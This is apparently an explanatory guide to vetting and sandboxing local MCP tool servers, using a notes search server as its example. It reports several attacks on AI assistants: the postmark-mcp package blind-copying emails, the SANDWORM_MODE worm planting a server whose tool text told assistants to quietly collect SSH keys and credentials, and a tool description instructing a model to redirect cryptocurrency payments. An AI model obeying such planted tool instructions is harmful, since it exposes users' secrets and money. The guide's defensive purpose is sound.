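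The notes owner can ignore the assistant's suggestion and look for a server in the notes service's documentation. The command `npm view @example/notes-search` then prints the package's maintainers, latest version and any deprecation notice without installing anything.

### Who publishes it, and whether they maintain it

Checking the publisher would have caught `postmark-mcp`, which the security company Koi called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The npm package let assistants send email through Postmark, a service companies use for messages such as invoices and password resets. The first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at the developer's domain. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that release to 17 September 2025.

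Postmark did not make the package, and said it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Its official server was in a GitHub repository of the same name, and Koi concluded that the package's developer had copied the code from there. Someone who looked for the npm package in Postmark's documentation would not have found it, and could have rejected it at version 1.0.0, long before it did any harm.

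A background check on the developer would have been less useful. Koi describes the developer as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without answering, but this did not remove the copies already on users' machines.

The damage is hard to estimate. Koi put it at about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but it assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and guessed how many emails each organisation sent. ThaiCERT counted about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. If both counts are right, the 1,500 downloads came from one unusually busy week, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

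If the notes service has no server of its own, the owner will have to rely on an independent developer. The server's name is poor evidence of who that developer is, since developers commonly add "-mcp" or "-mcp-server" to the name of the product they connect to. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages belonged to different developers. Most of these developers are probably honest and wrote servers for the same product, but an impostor's package would look the same in search results.

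The NSA recommends that organisations choose supported projects and put servers through their strictest existing code review. It also suggests listing approved servers in an internal registry so that staff don't have to search public ones.

### What a catalogue listing is worth

Many people find servers through public catalogues, some of which attach security labels to them. To test these labels, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a suspicious server to three of the largest catalogues, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The server offered one tool, a weather lookup, which called a function whose name was the same as that of a harmless function at the top of the file, except for one missing letter. The project's README stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three catalogues listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

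The test suggests that nobody read the README, but it does not show that these catalogues would miss real malware. The hidden function did nothing harmful, so an automated scanner had little to find.

The catalogues differ in what they check:

- **Code.** Smithery marks servers that its automated tools have scanned, and Glama gives each server a security label. MCP.so showed no security label at the time of the test.
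- **Identity.** The MCP project opened its own registry as a preview in September 2025. It stores descriptions of servers and not their code. Publishers have to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name, but the project leaves code scanning to others.
- **A hash only.** MCP bundles are the archive format of Claude Desktop Extensions. When a publisher lists one in the project's registry, the entry has to include a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the owner has the file that the publisher listed, and nothing about what it does. Authors can also sign a bundle, but they don't have to.

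Catalogues that only link to code have a further weakness, because someone else may be able to take over the linked account. Li and Gao collected 52,539 listings from four such catalogues in mid-2025, and more than 99% pointed to GitHub. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and 212 listings pointed to account names that were available for this reason. Another 304 pointed to accounts whose owners had changed their names, which frees the old name for somebody else. About 1% of the listings were therefore open to a takeover, although Li and Gao did not report that anyone had tried it. The notes owner would be at risk only when installing from the linked repository or copying a launch command from its README, since `npx` fetches packages from npm regardless of the listing's link.

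An attacker may be able to change a server's code without claiming an abandoned name. Among 5,659 sample configurations on MCP.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that server authors had pasted in by mistake, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have changed the author's code under the author's name. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

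Users don't make up for these gaps. Song and colleagues built an imitation catalogue of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people, most of them somewhat familiar with MCP, to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant. They chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. Choosing three at random would have included a malicious server about 71% of the time, so the participants were hardly screening for security. However, nobody had warned them, and one of the malicious servers was a weather service, which is a natural choice for planning a trip.

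The researchers then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. One person found all of them and eight found none. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 on average, and the other 14 found 0.7. These figures are rough because only 20 people took part, but typical users would probably do worse, since the participants came mainly from universities and research institutes and their contacts. In the interviews, at least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and the platforms' own security assurances make them trust a server more and look at it less closely.

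### What the launch command does

Some applications offer one-click installation, in which a link or button on a web page passes them a ready-made configuration entry. Until mid-2025, MCP had no rules for this, and an application could run whatever command the link contained without showing it to the user. When Delimarsky (2025) proposed rules in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, VS Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs. The project has since made the rules final.

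Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* contains the requirements as they stood in July 2026. Before an application with one-click installation connects a new local server, it must:

- show the exact command with all its arguments, without cutting anything off;
- make clear that the command runs code on the user's computer and could be dangerous;
- wait for the user's explicit approval, and let the user cancel.

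Everything else is a recommendation. Applications "should" highlight risky patterns such as `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), warn about commands that touch the home folder or SSH keys, and tell users that the server will have the same privileges as the application. The recommendation that would help most is to start servers in a sandbox with minimal access and let the user grant more when a server needs it. An application can therefore comply fully with MCP and still give the notes server the application's full privileges on the laptop after one click.

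The requirements don't cover an entry that the owner pastes into the configuration file by hand, and Delimarsky notes that servers already installed keep running as before. The dialog also shows only the command, not the code it fetches. Model Context Protocol gives an example of a malicious command that starts a package and then uses `curl` to upload the user's SSH key. A careful reader would notice the upload, but an attacker can instead put the code that steals the key inside the package, and the dialog then shows an ordinary `npx` command.

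People may also stop reading warnings. Nine of Song's 20 participants said they no longer looked closely at warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. Installation dialogs appear much less often than requests to approve a tool call, so they may hold people's attention better, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

Reading the notes entry takes less than a minute. It fetches one package, names one folder and holds one key, for the notes service. There are a few warning signs to look for in any entry:

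- a command that starts a shell, such as `bash -c` or `powershell`, because a shell can run several commands in a row;
- a package that comes from a web address instead of a registry;
- a long stretch of encoded text;
- a folder wider than the task needs, such as `/Users/sam` instead of `/Users/sam/Notes`;
- a key for a service that the server has no reason to use.

A different remedy applies to the products at the centre of the OX Security dispute, because they let outsiders write the command and no owner reads the entry before it runs.

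### Which version it runs

The original notes entry names a package and no version. These are its arguments, followed by a pinned form that names one exact release:

```json
"args": ["-y", "@example/notes-search", "/Users/sam/Notes"]
```

```json
"args": ["-y", "@example/notes-search@1.4.2", "/Users/sam/Notes"]
```

With the first form, the publisher decides what runs. Song and colleagues describe `npx` and `uvx` as fetching a fresh copy of the server on every launch, while Li and Gao describe this only for `npx` with the `latest` tag, which selects the newest release. Without a tag, the runner may reuse a copy it stored earlier, so the owner can't easily predict when the code will change. With the second form, `npx` runs version 1.4.2 until the owner edits the entry, and a publisher can't replace a released version on npm with different code. `uvx` accepts the same `@` notation.

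Pinning `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept users on the clean code, while users whose launch command followed the newest release would have started sending blind copies after the next fetch. Pinning would not have helped someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16, because only the check on the publisher would have protected them.

A pin covers the package that it names, but not necessarily the other packages on which that one depends. Authors often specify these loosely, for example as "any 2.x version", and Song and colleagues point out that attackers who turn a trusted server malicious often do so by updating a dependency. A stricter approach is to install the server once, into a folder of its own:

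```
mkdir ~/mcp-notes && cd ~/mcp-notes && npm init -y
npm install --save-exact --ignore-scripts @example/notes-search@1.4.2
```

npm then writes a lock file that records the exact version and hash of every dependency. The `--ignore-scripts` option stops packages from running code of their own during installation, although some packages with compiled parts won't work without it. The configuration entry now starts the installed copy directly (the file name depends on the package):

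```json
"command": "node",
"args": [
  "/Users/sam/mcp-notes/node_modules/@example/notes-search/index.js",
  "/Users/sam/Notes"
]
```

This launch command doesn't download anything, and it lets the owner, or a colleague who can read JavaScript, look through the code between installing it and running it.

Pinning a version also keeps out security fixes. Somebody who had pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-atlassian, the server in which Pluto Security found two serious flaws, would have kept the flaws until changing the version by hand. Pinning therefore only makes sense if the user also checks new releases regularly. Reviewing an update takes much less work than reviewing a whole server. The command `npm diff --diff=@example/notes-search@1.4.2 --diff=@example/notes-search@1.5.0` prints the lines that changed between two versions. For `postmark-mcp`, the same comparison between 1.0.15 and 1.0.16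 would have shown little more than one new line containing an unfamiliar email address.

It helps to record which version of a server is in use. The NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP tools with version numbers, patch history and known problems. An existing software inventory will probably be incomplete, because servers run through `npx` never register as installed applications or appear in the dependency files that code scanners read, according to Help Net Security. For one laptop, a text file with the package name, version, date and source of each server is enough.

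### What the configuration files already contain

Before adding the notes entry, the owner should read the existing entries. In February 2026, a worm called SANDWORM_MODE spread through npm and added its own server to people's AI assistants. The security company Socket described it first, and Raj (2026) published a further analysis, *SANDWORM_MODE*, on 23 February.

The worm arrived in packages with names that closely resembled popular ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, for example, `suport-color` did the same job as the widely used `supports-color` while the worm ran in the background. Socket found at least 19 such packages under two publisher names. The worm stole passwords and keys, including API keys for nine AI model providers, and used the npm and GitHub accounts it had compromised to publish more infected packages.

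The worm then set up a local tool server. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm*, it put the server's code in a hidden folder with a harmless-sounding name, such as `.dev-utils` or `.node-analyzer`, and added the server to the assistants' configuration files. The targets included Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and, according to SC Media, Claude Code. The server contained text instructing the assistant to quietly collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, npm tokens and any secrets in environment variables.

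The worm gained a way to restart whenever the assistant application opens. It probably also became harder to detect, because security software may be less likely to flag a coding assistant for opening a credentials file than to flag an unknown script for doing so.

MCP's consent rules would not have stopped the worm, because it edited the files directly instead of going through one-click installation. At the next launch, VS Code would normally show its trust dialog, while Claude Desktop would start the server without one. It isn't clear how many people the worm affected. SC Media reports that Socket thought the worm's makers were still testing it, and npm, GitHub and Cloudflare have since taken down the packages and infrastructure.

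The owner opens the configuration file of every assistant application on the laptop, including those that won't run the notes server, and accounts for each entry. An entry that runs a script from a hidden folder deserves particular suspicion. The stricter notes entry above also runs a script from a local folder, so the owner needs the written list to tell the two apart. An unexplained entry may have been added by other software, and the owner should find out where it came from before running the notes server.

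The owner should check again about a week after installing anything new. On developers' machines, SANDWORM_MODE waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its second stage, which collected more credentials and began spreading, so an afternoon's trial on a spare laptop would have missed that stage.

Reading the files also shows whether two servers offer tools with the same name. Li and Gao connected two servers to Cursor that each had a tool called `send_email`. Whichever one the model chose, Cursor called the tool from the server listed first in its configuration file. Cursor acknowledged this and classified it as a functional issue. If the laptop already had a server with a `search_notes` tool, the owner's searches could go to the wrong program.

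### What happens if the server changes after approval

After the owner approves a server, its code can change, as in `postmark-mcp`, or the tool definitions it sends to the model can change. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities or access to new data without anyone asking them again. Li and Gao found the same for tool definitions in the four applications they tested, which fetched new definitions on restart and did not check them.

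Pinning a server's version guards against new code, but a server can rewrite its own tool descriptions without an update, as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration did. To catch this, the application or an administrator can keep a copy of the server's `tools/list` reply from the day of approval and ask the owner to approve the server again if a later reply differs. That comparison would probably have missed `postmark-mcp`, where, by Koi's account, the only change was the line that added the blind copy, so the owner needs both defences.

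*Attested Tool-Server Admission*, a June 2026 proposal, would add a signed document and a fixed list of permitted tools for each server. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The application checks the signature against a list of keys its administrator trusts, and a strict application refuses any server that fails this check. The application also blocks calls to any tool not on the permitted list before sending them, even if the server advertises the tool and the model tries to call it. The application logs each decision.

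Alfredo Metere wrote the proposal, and his company, Enclawed, ships an implementation. He used a language model to generate attacks on the implementation, which refused all 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. This is good evidence that the implementation works as designed, but an exact-match list and a signature check should refuse such inputs anyway, so the results aren't evidence about malicious updates.

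The proposal fits remote servers better than local ones. Its preferred method is to publish the document at a fixed web address, which a stdio server doesn't have. The alternative is to send the document in the opening handshake, but MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake, so servers on the new version would need another place for it. A bigger problem is that a local server can only send the document once it is running, and by then its code already has the user's privileges. An application could avoid this by checking a signed file before launch, but the proposal does not describe that.

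The signature also covers the version number but not the code, and Metere relies on a separate monitoring system to handle changes after admission. Signed identity would probably have exposed `postmark-mcp` as an impostor if the administrator trusted only Postmark's key. It would not have helped if Postmark's own developers had added the line.

The list of permitted tools would still be useful for the notes server. If an update added a fourth tool named `share_note`, the application would refuse to call it until the owner agreed. But if the update kept the same three tools and changed `read_note` to send a copy of each note to the server's author, the list would not prevent it.

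## Limiting the files it can reach

A server that has passed every check before its first run still runs with the user's privileges, so the notes server can read or change nearly all of the user's files, although it needs only one folder. macOS asks the user before an application first opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, but that permission normally goes to the assistant application, and the servers it starts share it.

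Blocking a server from all files is rarely practical. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to list what 296 popular servers need from the computer, and found that 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. The owner therefore has to limit which files a server can reach. The options differ mainly in who enforces the limit, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

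| Limit | Who enforces it | What the notes server could still open |
|---|---|---|
| A folder path in the launch command | The server's own code | Everything, if the code ignores the path or checks it badly |
| MCP roots | The server's own code | The same |
| An operating-system sandbox | The operating system | Whatever the sandbox rules leave open |
| A container | The operating system and software such as Docker | The folders the owner mounts, and the container's own files |
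| A separate user account | The operating system's ordinary file permissions | Files that the other account may read |
| A virtual machine | The virtual machine software | The folders the owner shares with it |

### Limits that the server applies to itself

The folder path in the notes entry restricts the server only if the server's own code respects it. MCP had a feature called roots for the same purpose. An application that supports roots gives the server a list of folders to work in. A well-behaved server keeps to them, but the application cannot force it to. The MCP project deprecated roots in July 2026, in the same revision as sampling. An administrator who finds the feature in a product's documentation should not count it as a restriction.

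Even a non-malicious server can have bugs in the check that limits its file access. In 2025 the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in the MCP project's reference filesystem server, which is meant to give a model access only to chosen folders.

One flaw (CVE-2025-53110) came from comparing paths as plain text. The server checked whether the requested path began with the path of an allowed folder. If the owner had allowed `/Users/sam/Notes`, a request for `/Users/sam/Notes-private/salary.txt` would also pass, although that file is in a different folder.

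The other (CVE-2025-53109) involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another file or folder. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the code that caught this error was meant for files that did not exist yet, and it only checked whether the parent folder of the requested path was allowed. A link in the notes folder that pointed to the SSH key would fail the first check but pass the second, because the link itself was in an allowed folder. An attacker who could write through such a link could run code by changing a file that the computer runs automatically.

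Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws. They were ordinary programming mistakes, and an author who wanted the SSH key would simply leave the check out.

### How an operating-system sandbox stops a read

To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. For a sandboxed process, the kernel applies extra rules. If the notes server requests `/Users/sam/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel checks the rules and returns an error instead of the file. A misleading path or symbolic link doesn't get around the rules, because the kernel works out the real location itself. The server's code can't switch the rules off, and any program it starts inherits them.

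On a Mac the mechanism is Seatbelt, which Apple builds into macOS. A short text file, called a profile, holds the rules:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/sam/.ssh"))
```

If the owner saved this as `notes.sb` and put `sandbox-exec -f notes.sb` before `node` in the launch command, the server would get "Operation not permitted" when it tried to read the SSH folder. Everything else would stay open. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, also uses Seatbelt for the shell commands its model runs, but its profile begins with `(deny default)` and then lists what a command may do, according to Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code. Commands can't write to a folder that the list omits. Such profiles take more work to write because ordinary programs need many small permissions. Codex's profile has separate lines for reading hardware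 details, opening a terminal and supporting a Python feature.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap (`bwrap`), which gives a process its own view of the file system. Whoever launches the process chooses which folders it can see and which of those it can write to. If the SSH folder is left out, trying to read the key returns "No such file or directory". Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the kinds of requests a process can make to the kernel, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

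A sandbox can also fail to start. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 blocks a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* and Anthropic both explain how to load a security profile that allows it. If a required part is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. In GitHub's Copilot app, the command fails instead. An organisation that relies on a sandbox should check that it works on each kind of machine.

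### Containers, separate accounts and virtual machines

The assistant application runs whatever command the configuration entry contains, so the owner can add a limit there without any support from the application. This entry starts the notes server in a Docker container:

```json
"command": "docker",
"args": [
  "run", "-i", "--rm",
  "-v", "/Users/sam/Notes:/notes",
  "-e", "NOTES_API_KEY",
  "notes-search:1.4.2", "/notes"
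]
```

Here `notes-search:1.4.2` is an image, a packaged file system containing the server's code, which the owner has already built. The `-v` option makes the notes folder appear inside the container as `/notes`, and nothing else from the owner's home folder appears there. The `-i` option keeps standard input open, which stdio needs. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* warns against the `-d` option, because a container that runs in the background can't communicate with VS Code. Adding `:ro` after `/notes` in the `-v` line would make the folder read-only, which suits a server that only searches but would break `sync_notes`.

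Mounting either the whole home folder or Docker's control socket would undo the protection. Some published setup instructions may suggest mounting the home folder for convenience. The control socket is a special file through which a program can send Docker commands, including one to start another container with any folder mounted.

A flaw in Docker or the Linux kernel could let a malicious server escape its container, as Bühler and colleagues acknowledge about their own container-based system. On Macs and Windows, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, which adds a layer of isolation.

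Running the server under a separate user account limits it through the permissions that files already have. SSH keys are normally readable only by their owner, so the server could not open them, but it could read any file the owner had left open to everyone on the machine. The owner would also have to give the other account access to the notes folder and change the launch command to switch accounts. For one notes server, a container is easier to set up and probably exposes less.

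A virtual machine has its own operating system and kernel, and a server inside it can reach only the folders that the owner shares with the machine. The simplest approach is to run the whole assistant there too. Anthropic recommends a virtual machine, a container or its sandbox runtime for Claude Code users who want their tools, servers and commands behind one boundary. But the server then shares that space with the assistant. OpenAI cautions that a malicious project inside a development container can take anything available there, including the Codex login.

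### What the main applications do

| Application | Does it confine a local server's files? |
|---|---|
| VS Code, per-server setting | Yes, on macOS and Linux, if the user turns it on |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes, once the user enables its sandbox |
| Claude Code | No; its sandbox covers shell commands only |
| Codex | Probably not |
| Claude Desktop | No |
| Windows agent registry (preview) | Yes, but only for servers in a particular package format |

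VS Code has the most direct control. A user adds `"sandboxEnabled": true` to a stdio server's entry, together with rules for files and network addresses. However, VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically, on the reasoning that the server runs in a controlled environment. The setting may also not last in its present form. Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* demonstrates it in a session that uses the Local harness, an older component for running assistant sessions. Microsoft will remove that component in February 2027, according to its *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The replacement for the Local harness, the Copilot harness, uses one sandbox for the whole session, which can include MCP servers if the user configures it that way. Microsoft recommends running `/sandbox policy` in these sessions to check which limits are in force.

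GitHub's (2026) June preview of local sandboxes for Copilot's command-line tool focused on shell commands. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* now also describes a "Sandbox MCP servers" option, which is on by default once the user enables the sandbox. By default, sandboxed programs can access the working folder and the project around it. They can also read the settings and caches of developer tools, including the access tokens that package managers store there, unless the user turns off "Allow dev tool access".

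Copilot's sandbox is built on MXC, a Microsoft layer that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Microsoft warned in an early-preview README, reproduced in the notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft may have strengthened MXC since, but until it withdraws that warning, Copilot's sandbox is better protection against accidents than against a determined attacker.

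Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and local MCP servers run outside it "with your full access", in Anthropic's words. A sandbox rule that denies reads of the SSH folder would therefore not affect the notes server. The sandbox does help indirectly by preventing shell commands from writing to `.mcp.json`, the project file that lists servers. Otherwise, a command could add its own server, which Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox.

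It is less clear whether Codex would confine the notes server. By default, Codex sandboxes the commands its model runs, and OpenAI gives `git`, package managers and test runners as examples. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* lists the settings for a stdio server, and none turns on a sandbox. Agent Safehouse concluded in February 2026 that Codex confines only shell commands, but another passage of the same analysis describes all tool calls as sandboxed. It is safer to assume the notes server would run unconfined.

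Claude Desktop starts servers with the user's own permissions, the design that Anthropic declined to change after LayerX's report.

Microsoft is building containment into Windows. According to its documentation for the preview, servers in the company's on-device agent registry run under a separate agent account in a separate session (the environment Windows creates at sign-in). Microsoft (2026) says that separate sessions also keep an agent away from the user's clipboard, open windows and keyboard input. A contained server can use the internet but cannot open the user's files unless the user agrees.

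The notes server could not run contained as it stands. A contained server has to be a compiled `.exe` in Microsoft's MSIX package format, with its tool definitions declared in advance. MCP bundles cannot run contained either. Windows grants file consent to the assistant application, not to the individual server, so if the owner lets a document-editing server open the user's files, every other server in the same application can open them too.

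### Permission manifests

An Android app's author declares which permissions the app needs, and the system enforces the list. MCP has nothing similar. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that MCP applications often have access to sensitive resources without a good reason or the user's knowledge.

AgentBound is a proposal to fill that gap. Each server would come with a manifest that briefly describes it and lists its capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. The notes server would declare that it reads files, writes files, makes outgoing connections and reads environment variables. On the first run, the user would limit the file capabilities to a particular folder, choose read-only or read-write access, and approve the network address. A program called AgentBox would then start the server in a Docker container with only those permissions. If the application asked for something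 the manifest did not cover, AgentBox would stop.

Bühler and colleagues tested this with a server written to steal an SSH key. Without AgentBox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access limited as well, it could not open the key. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and AgentBox stopped nine of the attacks, one of them only in some of its forms. The other five stayed within the permissions the server legitimately had or worked through the model alone. One used a time-zone server whose tool description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments.

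Few authors will write manifests for servers that already work without them, so the researchers had AI models generate them from the source code, at a cost of about 17 cents each. They measured the accuracy in two ways:

- **Maintainers' verdicts.** They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers and got a clear answer from 21, of whom 17 accepted the manifest as it was. This is the source of the paper's 80.9%. With so few answers, the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower. One of the maintainers who objected said that the server only called online services and had no need to read files.
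- **Comparison with manifests written by hand.** Two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 servers, and the AI versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Most servers need only a few of the capabilities, so an empty manifest would also have agreed on most of them. By the researchers' count, 23 of the 29 disagreements were capabilities that the AI had left out. That kind of mistake breaks a server but doesn't expose any files.

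AgentBox slowed servers only slightly. In the researchers' measurements, it added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start time, excluding the package download, and less than a thousandth of a second to each file or network operation.

Manifests also have limits that better accuracy would not remove. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that the sensitive operations in MCP go well beyond files and other system resources, and vary too much for one permission system to cover. For example, permission to connect to api.notes.example would allow a server both to download notes and to delete them from the cloud account. A dishonest author could also declare every capability and hope that the user agrees, though a manifest would still make some requests look odd, such as camera access for a notes search tool. For now, AgentBound is a research system, and MCP does not require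 manifests.

### A configuration for the notes server

This configuration uses VS Code's per-server sandbox on a Mac and starts the pinned copy of the server that the owner installed earlier. It belongs in the user's own `mcp.json`, which the command "MCP: Open User Configuration" opens.

```json
{
  "inputs": [
    {
      "type": "promptString",
      "id": "notes-key",
      "description": "API key for the notes service",
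      "password": true
    }
  ],
  "servers": {
    "notes": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": [
        "/Users/sam/mcp-notes/node_modules/@example/notes-search/index.js",
        "/Users/sam/Notes"
      ],
      "env": { "NOTES_API_KEY": "${input:notes-key}" },
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["/Users/sam/Notes"],
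          "denyRead": [
            "/Users/sam/Library",
            "/Users/sam/Documents",
            "/Users/sam/Desktop",
            "/Users/sam/Downloads"
          ]
        },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.notes.example"] }
      }
    }
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": [
        "/Users/sam/.ssh",
        "/Users/sam/.aws",
        "/Users/sam/.config",
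        "/Users/sam/.npmrc"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `sandbox` object at the bottom applies to every sandboxed server in the file, so it lists the folders that no server should read. Amazon's and Google's command-line tools keep their cloud logins in `.aws` and `.config`, and the browser profile is inside `Library`. Permissions that grant access, such as `allowWrite`, only work inside a server's own entry. The `inputs` part makes VS Code prompt for the API key instead of storing it in the file. VS Code does not pass servers that need such input to Copilot harness sessions, so this one can't start there under different limits.

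The rules for reading and writing work in opposite directions. The owner grants write access folder by folder, but read access is open until a rule closes it. The notes server can therefore still reach a good deal:

| Files | Read | Change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key, cloud login, browser profile | No | No |
| The notes folder | Yes | Yes |
| The server's own code in `mcp-notes` | Yes | No |
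| Other assistants' configuration, such as `.cursor/mcp.json` | Yes | No |
| Command history and project folders elsewhere in the home folder | Yes | No |
| External drives | Yes | No |

Any folder the owner creates later is also readable until somebody adds it to the list. Some of the readable files contain keys, which are most likely to be in other assistants' configuration files. The write limit is useful on its own because it stops the server from adding itself to another assistant's configuration, as the SANDWORM_MODE worm did, or changing the scripts that run when a terminal opens. The server could still delete every note, so the owner needs a backup.

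Denying the whole home folder and reopening the notes folder would be neater, but VS Code has no setting that reopens a folder for reading. Claude Code's sandbox settings and the beta profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions* can do this, but those rules cover shell commands, not servers. An owner who wants the server to reach only the notes should use the Docker entry. That entry also leaves approval prompts on, which matters if a tool in the same session could send a private note to someone else.

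The owner can test the sandbox in a minute by temporarily changing `command` to `ls` and `args` to `["/Users/sam/.ssh"]`, starting the server and opening its output through "MCP: List Servers". The start will fail whether or not the sandbox works, since `ls` is not an MCP server. If the sandbox works, the output should contain a permission error instead of a list of files.

Rules that are too tight cause failures that can be hard to trace:

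- **`npx` in the launch command.** It stores packages in a cache folder in the home folder and downloads them from npm, and these rules block both. The installed copy avoids the problem. AgentBox deals with it by installing the package before it closes the network.
- **Node in a closed folder.** Some developers install Node with a version manager that keeps it in a hidden folder such as `.nvm`. If a rule denies reads of that folder, the server can't start.
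- **Notes in iCloud Drive.** macOS stores these files inside `Library`, so the server would start and then find nothing.
- **A search index.** A server that saves an index outside the notes folder may crash, or rebuild the index on every launch.
- **No write access to the notes.** Searching and reading would work, and `sync_notes` would fail.

If the sandbox blocks a path the server needs, the application may report only that the server failed to connect. Microsoft advises granting access to that path rather than turning off the sandbox. If the server's log does not name the path, someone with Codex installed can run the server's command with `codex sandbox macos --log-denials` in front of it. This applies Codex's rules rather than VS Code's, but the logged denials should help identify what the server was trying to reach.

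## Limiting its network connections

Under its sandbox rules, the notes server can still read every note, and perhaps a few stray keys in other files. Its outgoing connections determine where it could send them. Incoming connections matter only if a server listens on a port, a numbered address where a program accepts connections. The notes server needs one outgoing connection, to api.notes.example, and no incoming ones.

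### What an unrestricted server can reach

Without limits, a local server can connect to anything the laptop can.

| Destination | Example | What a malicious server could do |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Any website | Upload files or download more code |
| The home or office network | `192.168.1.1`, often a router | Change a device's settings, or read internal sites that don't ask for a password |
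| The same computer | `localhost:6379`, the usual port of the Redis database | Read or change data in a service that accepts any local program |
| A cloud provider's internal address | `169.254.169.254` | Collect cloud credentials, if the computer is a rented cloud machine |

The Model Context Protocol project warns that a malicious remote server could use false links during sign-in to trick an assistant application into contacting the last three. A local server can connect to them directly. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft browser standard, describes software on the user's device as already having the most privileged position on the user's network.

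macOS offers some protection. Like iOS and Android, it has a permission for apps that connect to the local network, as Google (2025) points out. The permission probably goes to the assistant application and not to each server, as it does for the Documents folder, so an owner who has allowed it once has probably allowed it for every server the application starts. It doesn't limit connections to the internet.

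### How a list of permitted domains works

The operating system's kernel identifies a connection's destination by its numeric IP address, not its domain name, and an online service's addresses can change at any time. Sandboxes therefore usually enforce a domain list with a proxy, a program that makes connections for others. The sandbox blocks all of the server's connections except those to the proxy. To reach api.notes.example, the notes server sends that name to the proxy, which checks it against the list, looks up the IP address, and connects or refuses. A server that ignores the proxy settings can't reach any domain, even a permitted one.

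GitHub documents the rules for its Copilot command-line tool in detail, and some of them are easy to get wrong:

- **Subdomains.** Allowing `notes.example` does not allow `api.notes.example`. Allowing `*.notes.example` covers the subdomains but not `notes.example` itself. Denying `notes.example` blocks both.
- **The first permitted host.** If the list has no permitted hosts, every host the owner hasn't denied stays open. Adding one closes the rest.
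- **Conflicts.** A denial overrides a permission. If a permitted name leads to several IP addresses and one of them is in a denied range, the proxy blocks the whole request.

The rule on conflicts is useful because whoever controls a domain can point it at any address, including `192.168.1.1` on the owner's network. Allowing the domain name allows that connection unless the owner has denied the private address ranges `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16`, along with `169.254.0.0/16`.

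On Windows, Copilot's host rules work only if "Allow local network" is on. If outgoing connections are also on and at least one host is permitted, Copilot automatically adds `localhost` to the permitted hosts. An owner who lists only api.notes.example could therefore also give the server access to services on the laptop itself, on versions of Windows that support such connections. Explicitly denying `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1` prevents this.

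### What the list can't stop

A domain list blocks the simplest theft, in which a server reads a file and sends it to a website run by the server's author. It doesn't restrict what the server sends to a permitted domain, and GitHub's rules can't limit access to particular paths on that domain. If the service accepts new notes, a malicious server could upload a stolen file as a note. It could even use an API key hidden in its code to put the note in the server author's account instead of the owner's.

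A list of allowed domains does not stop a server from leaking data through a domain on the list. The `postmark-mcp` package sent its blind copies through Postmark's email service, which it needed for its normal work, so a list containing only Postmark's domain would not have stopped them. The NSA describes a similar weakness in the GitHub MCP server, where users granted access to all their repositories at once. Malicious or compromised tools could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one without leaving GitHub. Large services where anyone can open an account, such as code hosting and cloud storage, are therefore the riskiest entries on a list.

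Data can also leave through the assistant's other tools. For example, if a search result leads the model to email a note, the email tool would make the connection, so a network rule on the notes server would not block it.

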